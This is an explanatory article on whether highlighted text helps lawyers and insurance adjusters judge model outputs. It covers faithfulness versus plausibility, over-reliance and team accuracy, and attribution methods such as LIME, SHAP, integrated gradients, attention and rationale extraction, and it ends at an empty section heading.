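# Text highlights as explanations in legal and insurance decision support: do they help professionals judge whether a model is right?

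## What text highlights are and what they are meant to tell a professional

A text highlight is a word, sentence or passage that software marks in a document as important to a model's output. Lawyers and insurance staff see highlights in programs that predict a court's finding, sort documents for a lawsuit, check a contract or work out who is liable for a car accident. The highlights serve as an explanation of the output, and the usual argument for them is that professionals can better judge whether to follow the output if they can see which text was important to it.

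Suppose an adjuster, the insurance employee who investigates a claim and decides liability or payment, receives this statement from a driver her company insures: "I was driving home on the main road. It was getting dark. I looked down for a second to turn off the radio. A grey car came out of a side road without its lights on and I ran into its door. I phoned you the same evening." She runs the statement through a model. The output is "insured liable", and the program has highlighted only the sentence about the radio. What has she learned about whether the answer is right?

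The highlight gives her some useful information, but not much. The highlighted sentence is an admission of inattention, which bears on liability, and she might have missed it on a busy day. But the grey car also bears on liability, probably more, since a driver who comes out of a side road normally has to give way. If the correct answer under the insurer's rules is "other driver liable", the program's answer is wrong even though the highlight led her to a true and relevant fact. She can find that out only by reading the sentence the program left unmarked.

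*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a highlight as a binary mask over the input, which marks each word with a one or a zero, where a one means the word was important to the decision. The mask doesn't show what rule connects the marked words to the answer, or how they weighed against the rest of the text, so readers fill that in for themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that one reader may take a highlight for a summary the model made before deciding, while another may take the same highlight for an attempt to justify a decision already made.

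They also distinguish three uses of highlights. A person disputing a decision can object that the model ignored a passage, or that the marked passage should have led to a different result. A developer debugging the model can check whether an error came from using the wrong text or from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right text. An adjuster uses highlights as advice when she does not yet know the correct answer, and she trusts the output more or less depending on whether the marked text is what she expected to matter.

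### The four tasks

In outcome prediction, the model takes a text about a case, usually its facts, and outputs the finding that a court or tribunal will probably reach. The judge decides the case, and a lawyer who consults the prediction decides whether to sue, settle or appeal. In document review, the model takes an email, memo or other file that a party has collected for litigation and labels it, for example as "relevant" or "privileged". A reviewing lawyer then decides whether the other side gets to see it. In contract checking, the model takes a contract and a claim about it, such as that the recipient may keep copies of confidential material, and outputs whether the contract supports the claim, contradicts it or does not mention it. A lawyer or contract manager then decides whether to sign or renegotiate. In liability assignment, the model takes statements and reports about an accident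 and proposes a liable party, and the adjuster decides who is liable.

Technically, these are all classification tasks, in which the model assigns a text one of a few labels. *Explainable NLLP* (natural legal language processing), a survey published in February 2026 by Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues, collected 40 papers on explaining legal language models and found that most concern classification, with outcome prediction as one of its main forms. Nearly all the explanations in those papers are local, which means they concern one output for one document. A highlight on one driver's statement does not show the adjuster which kinds of claims the model handles badly.

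The four tasks take effort and mistakes have consequences, so whether to rely on a model is a real question. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, observe that nobody really relies on a model to tell whether a 15-word laptop review is favourable, because people can see that for themselves. They searched 53 datasets used in research on explanations for those with a real application, realistic inputs, a task that is laborious or hard for people, and more than low risk. Only four datasets passed without quality problems. Two of them are legal, one consisting of non-disclosure agreements with claims to verify and the other of Indian court cases.

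### Faithfulness and plausibility

Many highlights are post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes for a finished model that was not built to give explanations. The procedure is often an attribution method, which scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. Other models produce highlights as part of making the prediction, and Resck and colleagues class these models as self-explaining. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise against assuming that such highlights accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. They argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still has to be verified, with the same tests that apply to post-hoc methods.

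Those tests should establish faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually used. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. An explanation can easily have one without the other, as the grey-car statement shows.

Suppose the model learned from old claims in which drivers at fault were more likely than others to phone the insurer on the day of the accident. It outputs "insured liable" because of the last sentence of the statement, which mentions such a call. Deleting that sentence reverses the output, but deleting the sentence about the radio does not change it. The yellow mark on the radio sentence is then plausible, because the adjuster accepts it as a sensible reason, but unfaithful, because that sentence did not affect the output.

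If the program marks the phone call instead, the highlight is faithful but implausible, since no adjuster would treat the time of a phone call as a ground for liability. This highlight is much more useful than the other one, because the adjuster would see at once that the model had relied on something irrelevant.

A model's answer can be wrong even when the highlight is both faithful and plausible. This would be true of the original highlight if the model did rely on the radio admission but gave the grey car too little weight.

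Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in a legal setting. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. They also argue that human readers cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A lawyer's approval of a highlight therefore measures its plausibility, which can be worth knowing but does not show what the model used.

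In legal work, it is also unclear what an explanation should explain. Resck and colleagues distinguish a legal explanation, which gives the grounds that would justify the result in law, from a model explanation, which describes how the software arrived at it. A model and a judge can reach the same result in quite different ways. Some legal scholars want only the legal grounds, but Resck and colleagues think both are necessary, since a purely legal justification would not reveal a biased model. The adjuster can read a highlighted sentence as either kind of explanation, "this is why the insured is liable" or "this is what moved the model", and the program does not make clear which is meant.

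Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure faithfulness. They cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use indirect tests, such as deleting sentences, as in the example above. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open validation problem, because the tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input, rather than simply whether it is faithful.

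A highlight can be useful without reflecting the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The markings have no connection with the model's reasoning, but people would still do better with this system than without it, because they would distrust the answers with marked punctuation. Highlights help a reader catch errors when how good they look correlates with whether the answer is right. Faithfulness might produce that correlation, but it doesn't have to, and it doesn't in the grey-car case.

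### Appropriate reliance and over-reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overriding it when it is right. All three terms describe what people do, regardless of how they feel about the software.

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues explain why people expect explanations to help both when a model is right and when it is wrong. An explanation can stop someone from rejecting a correct output if the model was right for the right reasons and the explanation shows those reasons. It can stop someone from accepting a wrong output if it contains something illogical, self-contradictory or at odds with what the person knows. The second benefit depends on the model's errors looking like errors, which is true of a highlight on the phone call but not of one on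 the radio.

Over-reliance is harder to count than to define because an adjuster who agrees with a wrong output may have followed the model or made the same mistake on her own, as Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues note. One remedy is to ask for her decision before and after she sees the output. Another is to compare her decisions with those of colleagues who work unaided. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns judgments against parties who failed to respond to a lawsuit, counts over-reliance only where assisted reviewers accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers got right.

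*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the definition fails to separate the difficulty of judging how likely the model is to be right from the difficulty of making the best choice given that judgment. An adjuster who follows a model that is right 95% of the time, on a claim with no visible warning sign, has probably chosen sensibly even if the model turns out to be wrong. The objection is reasonable for single decisions, but over many claims the counts still show how often adjusters follow wrong outputs.

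### What the team gets right

The counts combine into one figure for the accuracy of the professional and the model together. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, start from the fact that, when there are only two possible answers, a final decision can be correct in just two ways: the person followed a correct output or overrode a wrong one. Let a be the model's accuracy, and let error recovery be the share of the model's wrong outputs that the person decides correctly. Then:

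team accuracy = a × (share of correct outputs followed) + (1 − a) × (error recovery)

Suppose the adjuster's model is right on 80% of claims, and she follows 90% of its correct outputs and corrects 30% of its errors. Team accuracy is then 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. Out of 100 claims, she corrects 6 that the model got wrong but gets 8 wrong that it got right, so accuracy is two points lower than if the insurer accepted every output unread.

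To be more accurate than the model alone, the adjuster must correct more errors than she introduces, which here requires an error recovery above 40%. The required recovery rises steeply as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time and she still overrides one in ten correct outputs, she introduces 9.5 errors per 100 claims and can correct at most 5, so she cannot be more accurate than the model alone.

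Assisted decisions should be compared with the adjuster's unaided decisions as well as with the model's. If she would decide 70% of claims correctly on her own, 78% with assistance is a gain for her, and the insurer may have legal reasons to keep a person in charge anyway. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues ask a team to beat both the model alone and the human alone. Assisted reviewers generally did so in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, though they too accepted some wrong recommendations.

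Now suppose the insurer adds highlights and the adjuster's behaviour changes. The table shows invented examples of what could happen over 100 claims, again with an 80% accurate model and two possible answers.

| Adjuster's behaviour | Correct outputs followed (of 80) | Errors recovered (of 20) | Claims on which she agrees with the model | Claims decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before highlights | 72 | 6 | 86 | 78 |
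| Highlights make every output more convincing | 76 | 1 | 95 | 77 |
| She accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Highlights expose some of the errors | 72 | 12 | 80 | 84 |

In the second row, she agrees with the model more often. She might well also report more trust in it, feel surer of her decisions and close claims faster, since agreeing takes less time than working out an alternative. A software buyer is likely to look at these measures and would see improvement in all of them, even though team accuracy has dropped by a point and she misses 19 wrong outputs instead of 14.

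The third row is a trap of a different sort. Accuracy goes up by two points, and a trial that recorded only accuracy would count this as a success for the highlights, although the adjuster has stopped contributing anything. Schoeffer and colleagues warn about exactly this: an intervention can raise accuracy merely by making people go along with the model more often. One has to look at error recovery separately. (The formula also counts every mistake the same, which a law firm would not do. Handing a privileged letter to the other side is usually far worse than withholding an irrelevant one.)

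Questionnaires about trust cannot replace these counts. Trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole, and Schoeffer and colleagues describe it as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, an adjuster under time pressure may follow a model she distrusts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, likewise report that measuring trust does not show whether people rely on a model appropriately. They found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through participants' behaviour, but 20 of these used novices, who may miss what an adjuster would notice about a grey car coming out of a side road.

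## How the highlighted words are chosen

A program highlights the words, sentences or paragraphs with the highest attribution scores. The simplest way to get a score is to delete one piece of the text, run the model again and see how much its confidence drops. Most other methods refine this test or replace it with something that needs less computation, and several have the same faults.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

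Take a shorter version of the driver's statement: "I was driving home on the main road. I looked down for a second to turn off the radio. A grey car came out of a side road and I ran into its door." Suppose the model gives "insured liable" a probability of 0.85. The program runs the model three more times, leaving out a different sentence each time, and computes

score of a sentence = p(whole text) − p(text without that sentence)

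| Sentence left out | Probability of "insured liable" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | |
| Main road | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Radio | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Grey car | 0.95 | −0.10 |

The radio sentence ranks first, the main road second and the grey car last. The grey car has a negative score because the model is more confident that the insured is liable when that sentence is removed. A program that marks only supporting text will leave it unmarked. This approach is common. For example, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, define rationales as words that positively support the prediction. It serves the adjuster poorly, because the program discards the one score that would direct her to the counter-evidence. Marking text with negative scores in a second colour would preserve that information.

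Now suppose the driver adds a fourth sentence: "I only saw it late because of the radio."

| Sentences left out | Probability of "insured liable" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.86 |
| First radio sentence | 0.84 |
| Second radio sentence | 0.85 |
| Both radio sentences | 0.40 |
| Grey car | 0.95 |

The two radio sentences now score 0.02 and 0.01, although the output depends on them almost entirely. Deleting either one barely changes the output, because the other still states the same fact. If the main-road sentence still scores 0.02, it ranks level with the admission that decided the case. Claims files contain a lot of this repetition, because the driver's statement, the police report and the adjuster's notes all describe the same accident. Deleting sentences in pairs would reveal the overlap here, but a file of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs, and this method could still miss a fact that appears three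 times.

### LIME and SHAP: deleting many combinations

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, deletes random combinations of words or sentences, records the model's probability for each reduced text, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Let zᵢ be 1 if piece i is still in the text and 0 if it is gone. LIME looks for the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) × [p(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ)]²

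where the sum runs over the reduced texts and π(z) is larger for texts that are closer to the original. The weight wᵢ is the score of piece i.

If we keep the main road and grey car sentences in the four-sentence statement and delete one, both or neither of the radio sentences, we get four texts. If all four count equally, the best fit gives the radio sentences scores of 0.235 and 0.225, so both stand out. But if π gives almost no weight to the text that lacks both, the scores fall to 0.02 and 0.01, the same as with single deletions. Whether the program highlights the admission therefore depends on a setting that the adjuster never sees. LIME also uses a random sample of deletions, so two runs on the same statement can produce different highlights. And a weighted sum cannot show that two sentences matter only in combination.

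SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Start with an empty text, add the pieces back in some order, and note how much the probability changes when piece i enters. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ p(S with i) − p(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of pieces that does not contain i, |S| is the number of pieces in S, and n is the number of pieces in the text. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in S come before i.

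With the same two sentences fixed, the first radio sentence enters before the second in half the orders and raises the probability by 0.45. In the other half it enters afterwards and adds 0.02, so its average is 0.235. The second radio sentence gets 0.225. The two values add up to 0.46, so together the sentences get credit for the full effect of the radio. However, if a file states a fact ten times, each statement may get only about a tenth of the credit and fall below the cut-off for a highlight.

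The main weakness of SHAP is the amount of computation it needs. A text of only 20 sentences has more than a million possible subsets, so programs sample a limited number of orders in which to add the sentences. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which adds pieces of the text one at a time in a random order and scores each piece by how much the output changes.

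Every method that deletes text also gives the model documents unlike those it learned from. If deletion reduces an accident report to "I was driving home on the main road", the model's probability for that text may not be very meaningful. But deletion, LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs, so an insurer can apply them to purchased software whose inner workings it cannot inspect, as long as the software returns probabilities.

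### Gradients: measuring the slope

With access to the inside of the model, a program can avoid most of the reruns. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. Gradient times input multiplies the two:

score of word i = xᵢ × ∂p/∂xᵢ

where xᵢ stands for the word's numbers and the program adds up the products over the list. A single backward pass through the network gives the scores of all the words at once.

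Gradient times input can miss an influential word because the gradient measures only the slope at the actual text, which can be flat where the word has already had its full effect. Suppose x stands for the radio sentence, with 0 for absent and 1 for present. As x grows from 0 to 0.3, the probability of "insured liable" climbs steadily from 0.40 to 0.85, then stays there. At x = 1 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives the radio sentence a score of zero.

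Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the slope along the whole way from an uninformative baseline b to the actual text x:

score of word i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂p(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, the slope is 1.5 over the first 30% of the way and zero afterwards. The average slope is 0.45, the same value the deletion test gave in the three-sentence statement. The scores of all the words add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the document and for the baseline.

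Someone has to choose the baseline, and because each score measures a difference from it, a different baseline can produce different highlights. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, use a list of zeros. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, use padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length. Another problem is that the points between the baseline and the actual text do not correspond to any text.

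Staliūnaitė and her co-authors also tried a contrastive method, which explains why the model chose one label instead of a particular alternative. An adjuster might ask, for example, why the output was "insured liable" and not "shared fault". The method keeps only the part of the model's internal representation that separates those two labels and measures how masking a passage changes that part. This suits legal work quite well, because lawyers usually argue about two or three plausible answers.

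### Attention weights

Many language models compute attention weights while making a prediction, and a program can display these weights with almost no extra computation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this kind that predicts which statutes apply to a case, and suggests that insurers could use the same design with policy clauses in place of statutes.

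The model turns the text of the statute into a query vector q and each sentence j of the case into a key vector kⱼ, both with 100 numbers. It then computes

aⱼ = (kⱼ · q) / √100

αⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σ exp(aₘ)

where the sum runs over all the sentences m in the case. The first line measures how well the sentence matches the statute. The second turns the matches into positive weights that add up to one. The model averages the sentences using these weights and passes the result through two more layers to get a probability. It does this several times per statute, with separate sets of weights known as attention heads, and the program shows the sentence with the highest weight in each head. For the Indian provision on theft from a building, one such sentence told how the complainant found a storeroom open and his machinery missing.

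For the three-sentence accident statement, the raw match a might be 1 for the main road, 2.5 for the radio and 3 for the grey car. The attention weights are then 0.08, 0.35 and 0.57, so the program highlights the grey car. But a weight shows only how much of a sentence went into the average, and the later layers determine whether the sentence pushed the output up or down. An adjuster who sees "insured liable" next to a highlighted grey car would naturally assume the car was the reason, even though it was the main point against liability. Scaled attention, one of the methods that Chrysostomou and Aletras tested, recovers the direction by multiplying each weight by its gradient, α × ∂p/∂α.

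Researchers have also argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions. According to Pawar and colleagues, Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could lead to equivalent predictions, and concluded that the weights often fail to explain them. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers an explanation, though not necessarily the only one. That reply is fair, but it doesn't help the adjuster much. If other weights would have led to the same output, the highlight on her screen doesn't establish that the output depended on the marked sentence. Testing this requires deleting the sentence and checking whether the output changes, and Pawar and colleagues run a check of this kind on their own model.

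### Extracting a rationale

All these methods produce scores, but the scores do not determine how much text to mark. Usually someone sets one rule in advance for every document, such as marking the ten highest-scoring words, the highest-scoring fifth of the document, or the highest-scoring unbroken run of words. Rationale extraction instead chooses the passages as part of the computation.

**Masked Rationale Creation (MaRC)**, the method of Brinner and Zarrieß, leaves the model unchanged and searches for the best mask for one document at a time. Each word gets a mask value λ between 0 and 1, and the program blends the word with padding b accordingly:

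x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)b

A word with λ = 1 stays in the text and a word with λ = 0 disappears. The complement x̃ᶜ swaps the two, so that it contains whatever the mask has removed. If c is the output to explain and L is the logarithm of its probability, the program adjusts the mask in many small steps to minimise

−L(x̃, c) + L(x̃ᶜ, c) + Ω₁ + Ω₂

The first term rewards sufficiency, which means the model should be confident when it sees only the marked text. The second rewards comprehensiveness, which means the model should not be confident when it sees only the remaining text. The penalty Ω₁ grows with the square of the average mask value, which discourages marking everything.

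Ω₂ is for compactness. MaRC doesn't set each λ directly. It gives every word i a weight wᵢ and a spread σᵢ, and computes the mask value of word j as

λⱼ = sigmoid( Σ wᵢ × exp(−(i − j)² / σᵢ) )

where the sum runs over all words i, and the sigmoid squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A highly weighted word therefore pulls its neighbours into the highlight with it. Ω₂ is proportional to minus the average of log σᵢ, so it rewards wide spreads and hence unbroken passages.

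The repeated radio fact shows why the second term is needed. One radio sentence is enough to make the model confident, so a program that optimized only for a short, sufficient rationale would mark one and leave the other in the complement, where it would make "insured liable" probable too. To lower that probability, the mask has to cover both sentences. When Brinner and Zarrieß removed the term in a test on film reviews, the comprehensiveness score fell from 0.518 to 0.304.

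MaRC is slow because each mask takes hundreds of runs of the model. Brinner and Zarrieß report two to three minutes per text with BERT, an older and fairly small language model. Compactness is meant to make highlights readable, since "good" means little to a reader who can't see the "not" in front of it. But it can also extend a highlight to neighbouring words that hardly affected the output, and the reader can't tell which words those are.

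According to Namazov and colleagues, the original version of MaRC explained the correct label from the dataset. They switched to explaining the label that the model predicted, because no one has the correct label when the software is in use.

**Instance-Specific Rationale extraction (ISR)**, which Chrysostomou and Aletras devised, starts from the observation that no single attribution method works best on every document. For each document, the program:

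1. scores the words with several methods, such as attention, integrated gradients and LIME;
2. forms a candidate rationale from the top scores of each method;
3. masks each candidate Rᵢ in turn and measures the change in output, δᵢ = Δ(M(x), M(x without Rᵢ)), where M is the model and Δ is a distance between its two outputs;
4. keeps the candidate with the largest δ.

It can choose the length in the same way, and it can also choose between scattered words and one unbroken passage. Chrysostomou and Aletras limited the length to 10% or 20% of the text. On long texts, they tried lengths in steps of 2% of the text instead of one word, which made the search about seven times faster.

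In the three-sentence statement, suppose attention highlights the grey car and LIME highlights the radio. Masking the grey car changes the probability by 0.10 and masking the radio changes it by 0.45, so ISR correctly keeps LIME's highlight. With the radio stated twice, however, masking either radio sentence changes the probability by at most 0.02, while masking the grey car changes it by 0.09. If the rationale can be only one sentence long, ISR will now mark the grey car as the explanation for "insured liable". This error comes from ISR's reliance on deletion, which can miss evidence that is stated twice. ISR also ignores whether masking raises or lowers the probability, at least with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Chrysostomou and Aletras use in their main results and which measures only the size of a change.

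A candidate passage can also be selected without any good reason behind it. Namazov and colleagues include random scoring among the seven methods in their version, so a randomly chosen passage can become the rationale if masking it changes the output most.

**Paragraph-level extraction** builds the selection into the model. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, 2021) trained such a model on about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It reads the numbered paragraphs that state the facts and predicts which articles of the human rights convention the applicant says the state has violated. One part of the network scores each paragraph between 0 and 1, and only paragraphs scoring above 0.5 are passed to the part that makes the prediction.

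Nobody has to mark paragraphs by hand for the training. The model learns which ones to select from penalties that the researchers add to its ordinary prediction error. The sparsity penalty, for instance, is

| T − (z₁ + … + z_N) / N |

where N is the number of paragraphs and T is the share that the model should select. Chalkidis and colleagues set T at 30%, roughly the share of fact paragraphs that the court itself refers back to in its decisions. Another penalty requires the selected paragraphs to predict better than the rejected ones. The researchers added a new one, called singularity, which requires the selection to beat a randomly drawn set of paragraphs as well. They dropped a penalty for gaps between selected paragraphs, because it didn't help. A paragraph in these judgments makes sense alone, so there is no particular reason why the important ones should be next to each other.

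The appeal of this design is that the prediction comes only from the highlighted paragraphs, though rejected paragraphs can still affect it indirectly. Before the selection, two layers of the network let every paragraph's representation absorb information from the others, and Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that some information probably leaks from rejected paragraphs into selected ones. An organisation also has to train the whole model this way from the start, so it can't use the method to explain a classifier it already has.

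### Long documents and the unit marked

BERT and its relatives can process at most 512 tokens at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The judgments that Namazov and colleagues used average about 4,300 tokens, so a typical one needs at least nine chunks. Their hierarchical model encodes each chunk separately with LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text, and then combines the chunks to make one prediction about the whole case. The original MaRC set-up instead used one randomly chosen chunk to represent each document, which might be enough for a film review but would leave out most of a typical judgment.

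Chunking affects the highlights in several ways. A boundary can split a sentence, and the "it" in one chunk may refer to a car in another. The model combines facts from different chunks only in the second stage, after compressing each chunk, so a word's score has to be traced back through two levels. Longer documents also contain more repetition, which makes near-zero scores like those in the deletion example more likely. Some text may also be left out entirely, since Chalkidis and colleagues could fit only up to 50 paragraphs of 256 words each on their hardware. Text beyond such a limit cannot influence the output, and a reader who sees it unmarked may wrongly conclude that the model processed it and gave it little weight.

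The remaining choice is whether to mark words, sentences or paragraphs. Marking individual words is the most precise option, but the result can be unreadable. Namazov and colleagues set ISR to mark unbroken runs of at least five tokens, and on a Russian property case it still produced fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on" and "000 . 8 . on 28". The second seems to be the end of a sum of money, a paragraph number and the start of a date. ISR does not favour grammatical units. It marked about 45 passages per judgment, averaging 13 tokens, while MaRC marked 29, averaging 18 tokens. A program could widen each fragment to the full sentence, but it would then also mark words that the method had not selected.

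Highlighted paragraphs are readable, but there can be a lot of them. If 30% are marked, a judgment with 50 paragraphs has 15 marked ones, which could amount to nearly 4,000 words. Sentences are a reasonable compromise for texts such as accident statements. Pawar and colleagues mark whole sentences, but their model ignores sentence order, and the order of events in an accident can determine who was at fault.

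Programs that score words but display paragraphs also need a rule for combining the scores, and the rule can change the ranking. Suppose one paragraph has 20 words that score 0.01 each and another has 4 words that score 0.04 each. Adding the scores ranks the longer paragraph higher (0.20 to 0.16), while averaging them ranks the shorter one higher (0.04 to 0.01). Staliūnaitė and colleagues added up the integrated-gradients scores for each paragraph. For the contrastive method, they masked entire paragraphs from the start because masking every token in such long documents would have taken too much computation.

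### Which methods researchers use in 2025 and 2026

The older methods are still standard. In the papers that Resck and colleagues surveyed, models that explain themselves mostly do so through attention weights, while LIME and gradient methods are prominent among the post-hoc explanations. Both groups mostly highlight words. Newer work has moved towards longer units. The statute model of December 2025 uses attention to mark sentences. In January 2026, Namazov and colleagues adapted MaRC and ISR to mark multiple passages in a judgment. They compared these methods with attention, scaled attention, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME and DeepLift (which compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a neutral text). These are all research systems, and commercial contract or claims software may use other methods.

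Several of the methods are harder to apply to large language models. Pawar and colleagues also gave their task to GPT-4o mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, which returned a yes or no for each statute and a written explanation of up to two sentences. Customers cannot access such a model's gradients or attention weights, so they can only use methods that change the text and compare the outputs. Even those methods would need some care here, because a summarisation program had already cut each case down to its 25 most important sentences before the model saw it. Deleting sentences can show which of the 25 mattered to the model, but not what the program left out.

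## Two opposed views: highlights as a check and highlights as persuasion

When a professional reads the marked text next to the model's answer, supporters of highlights expect her to check the answer against the text, while sceptics expect her to use the text to convince herself that the answer is right.

### One passage can prove the label

The favourable view is most convincing in document review, where a party to a lawsuit has to hand over documents that fall within the scope of a request ("responsive" documents). One responsive passage makes the whole document responsive. An attorney who sees such a passage highlighted can therefore confirm the label by reading it, even if the highlight doesn't show what the model relied on.

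A highlighted passage can show that a document is responsive, but an irrelevant highlight doesn't prove that it is unresponsive, because a responsive passage may come later. This check also doesn't work for the driver's statement, where no single sentence settles liability and the adjuster has to weigh the mention of the radio against the mention of the grey car.

Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, tested whether a program could find the decisive passages. Most of them worked for Ankura, a consulting firm that had built the method into its document-review product. Their data came from a concluded legal matter in which attorneys had coded 688,294 documents and marked a rationale in each responsive one. They dropped rationales that were very short, very long or that they could not locate in the text, which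 left 23,791 responsive documents, and then added 365,742 unresponsive ones.

They trained a logistic regression model, which adds up a weight for each word, on the attorneys' labels for whole documents. They then split each document into overlapping passages and scored each passage in three ways: by running the model on the passage alone, by deleting the passage and measuring the drop in the document's score, and by adding up the weights of the passage's most predictive words. For documents the model correctly flagged, the table shows how often the top-scoring passages under the first method included one that matched the attorney's rationale.

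| Passage length | Top passage | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 33% | 56% | 67% |
| 100 words | 42% | 66% | 77% |
| 200 words | 54% | 77% | 87% |

Deletion did about as well for the top 50-word passage but fell behind when the program could show several. Mahoney and colleagues suggest that some documents contain more than one responsive passage, which is the problem of the twice-mentioned radio again. Adding up word weights found only 16% of rationales with the top 50-word passage, and combining the three scores barely improved on the best single one. (A match required an overlap of more than half, though the paper defines this once as half of the longer text and once as half of the shorter.)

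Mahoney and colleagues conclude that, for at least a third of the documents, reviewers would need to read only 50 words. But a reviewer doesn't know which documents those are. When the top passage looks irrelevant, she must either read on, and lose the time she was supposed to save, or risk rejecting a correct label.

*Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (Chhatwal, Keeling and colleagues, 2019), an earlier experiment on the same documents, compared this kind of model with one trained on the passages the attorneys had marked as rationales. The ordinary model's top 50-word passage overlapped the rationale in 44% of responsive documents, compared with 48% for the specially trained model. With 200-word passages, the ordinary model did better, 60% to 45%. Its performance matters in practice because attorneys rarely have time to mark rationales for training. The 44% is higher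 than the 35% that Mahoney and colleagues report for all responsive documents, probably because Chhatwal and colleagues counted any overlap as a hit.

They also projected that an attorney who read only the top 50-word passage of each responsive document would skip an average of 920 words out of 970. But she would miss the marked rationale more than half the time.

Neither team gave the passages to attorneys and recorded what they decided, so both papers' claims that highlights would make review faster and attorneys more confident are predictions. Both papers mention the confusion that arises when a model flags an irrelevant document, but their recall figures leave out such documents because they contain no rationale to find. If the best passage in a wrongly flagged email is about lunch, an attorney might notice the error at once, or she might persuade herself that the passage is relevant.

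In these papers, the best evidence that highlights can expose errors comes from documents the model had wrongly rejected. Mahoney and colleagues trained a model to find messages about manatee protection among the public emails of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida. One email thread scored 34.82, below the cut-off of 50. A passage near its start, which objected to speedboat races in manatee habitat, scored 86.95 alone. The rest of the thread, which dealt with administrative matters, scored 2.92 and had lowered the overall score. Sending reviewers the high-scoring passages from rejected documents is a sensible use of the technique. Mahoney and colleagues report similar results in confidential matters, but they don't say how many such errors the search finds or how many false alarms it raises.

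### Disputes, debugging and advice

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish three uses for highlights: disputing a decision, debugging a model and taking advice. These uses extend the favourable view beyond document review, but they also depend more on the highlight showing what the model actually used. A driver who objects that the model ignored the grey car has a valid complaint only if the unmarked sentence about the car played no part in the decision. A developer who sees the radio sentence marked will look for the fault in how the model handles inattention, and will waste her time if the sentence about the phone call caused the error.

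Jacovi and Goldberg show that a highlight can hide the reason for a decision even when a model first selects some text and then predicts from the selection alone. In their invented example, a model classifies a film review that mentions Iran and calls the film "disappointing" in passing. The selecting part reacts to "Iran", which went with negative reviews in its training data, but passes on only "disappointing", because that word will lead the predicting part to the same answer. In the driver's case, the selecting part could react to the same-evening phone call but pass on only the radio sentence. The phone call would then be the reason for the decision, but the highlight would not show it, even though the highlight was the only text the predicting part received.

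Jacovi and Goldberg also checked whether the pattern of the marks could reveal a model's output. A separate classifier, given only the positions of the marked words in film reviews, correctly predicted one model's output 69% of the time and another's 54%, where chance was 50%. So nothing in the design prevents the models from using the pattern, though they acknowledge that this result doesn't prove the models did.

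Their remedy is to have the model decide first, using the full text. The program then selects a passage, and the model has to reach the same decision from that passage alone. This guarantees that the passage supports the output, which is a clear improvement for disputes and debugging. For an adjuster taking advice, it has drawbacks as well as benefits, because she gets a supporting passage whether the output is right or wrong, and the program can still leave the grey car unmarked.

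Jacovi and Goldberg are sceptical of convincing explanations. They argue that whoever gives an explanation may want to persuade, but the person who receives it wants to understand the decision. They therefore call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, especially when the model is wrong.

### The argument over attention

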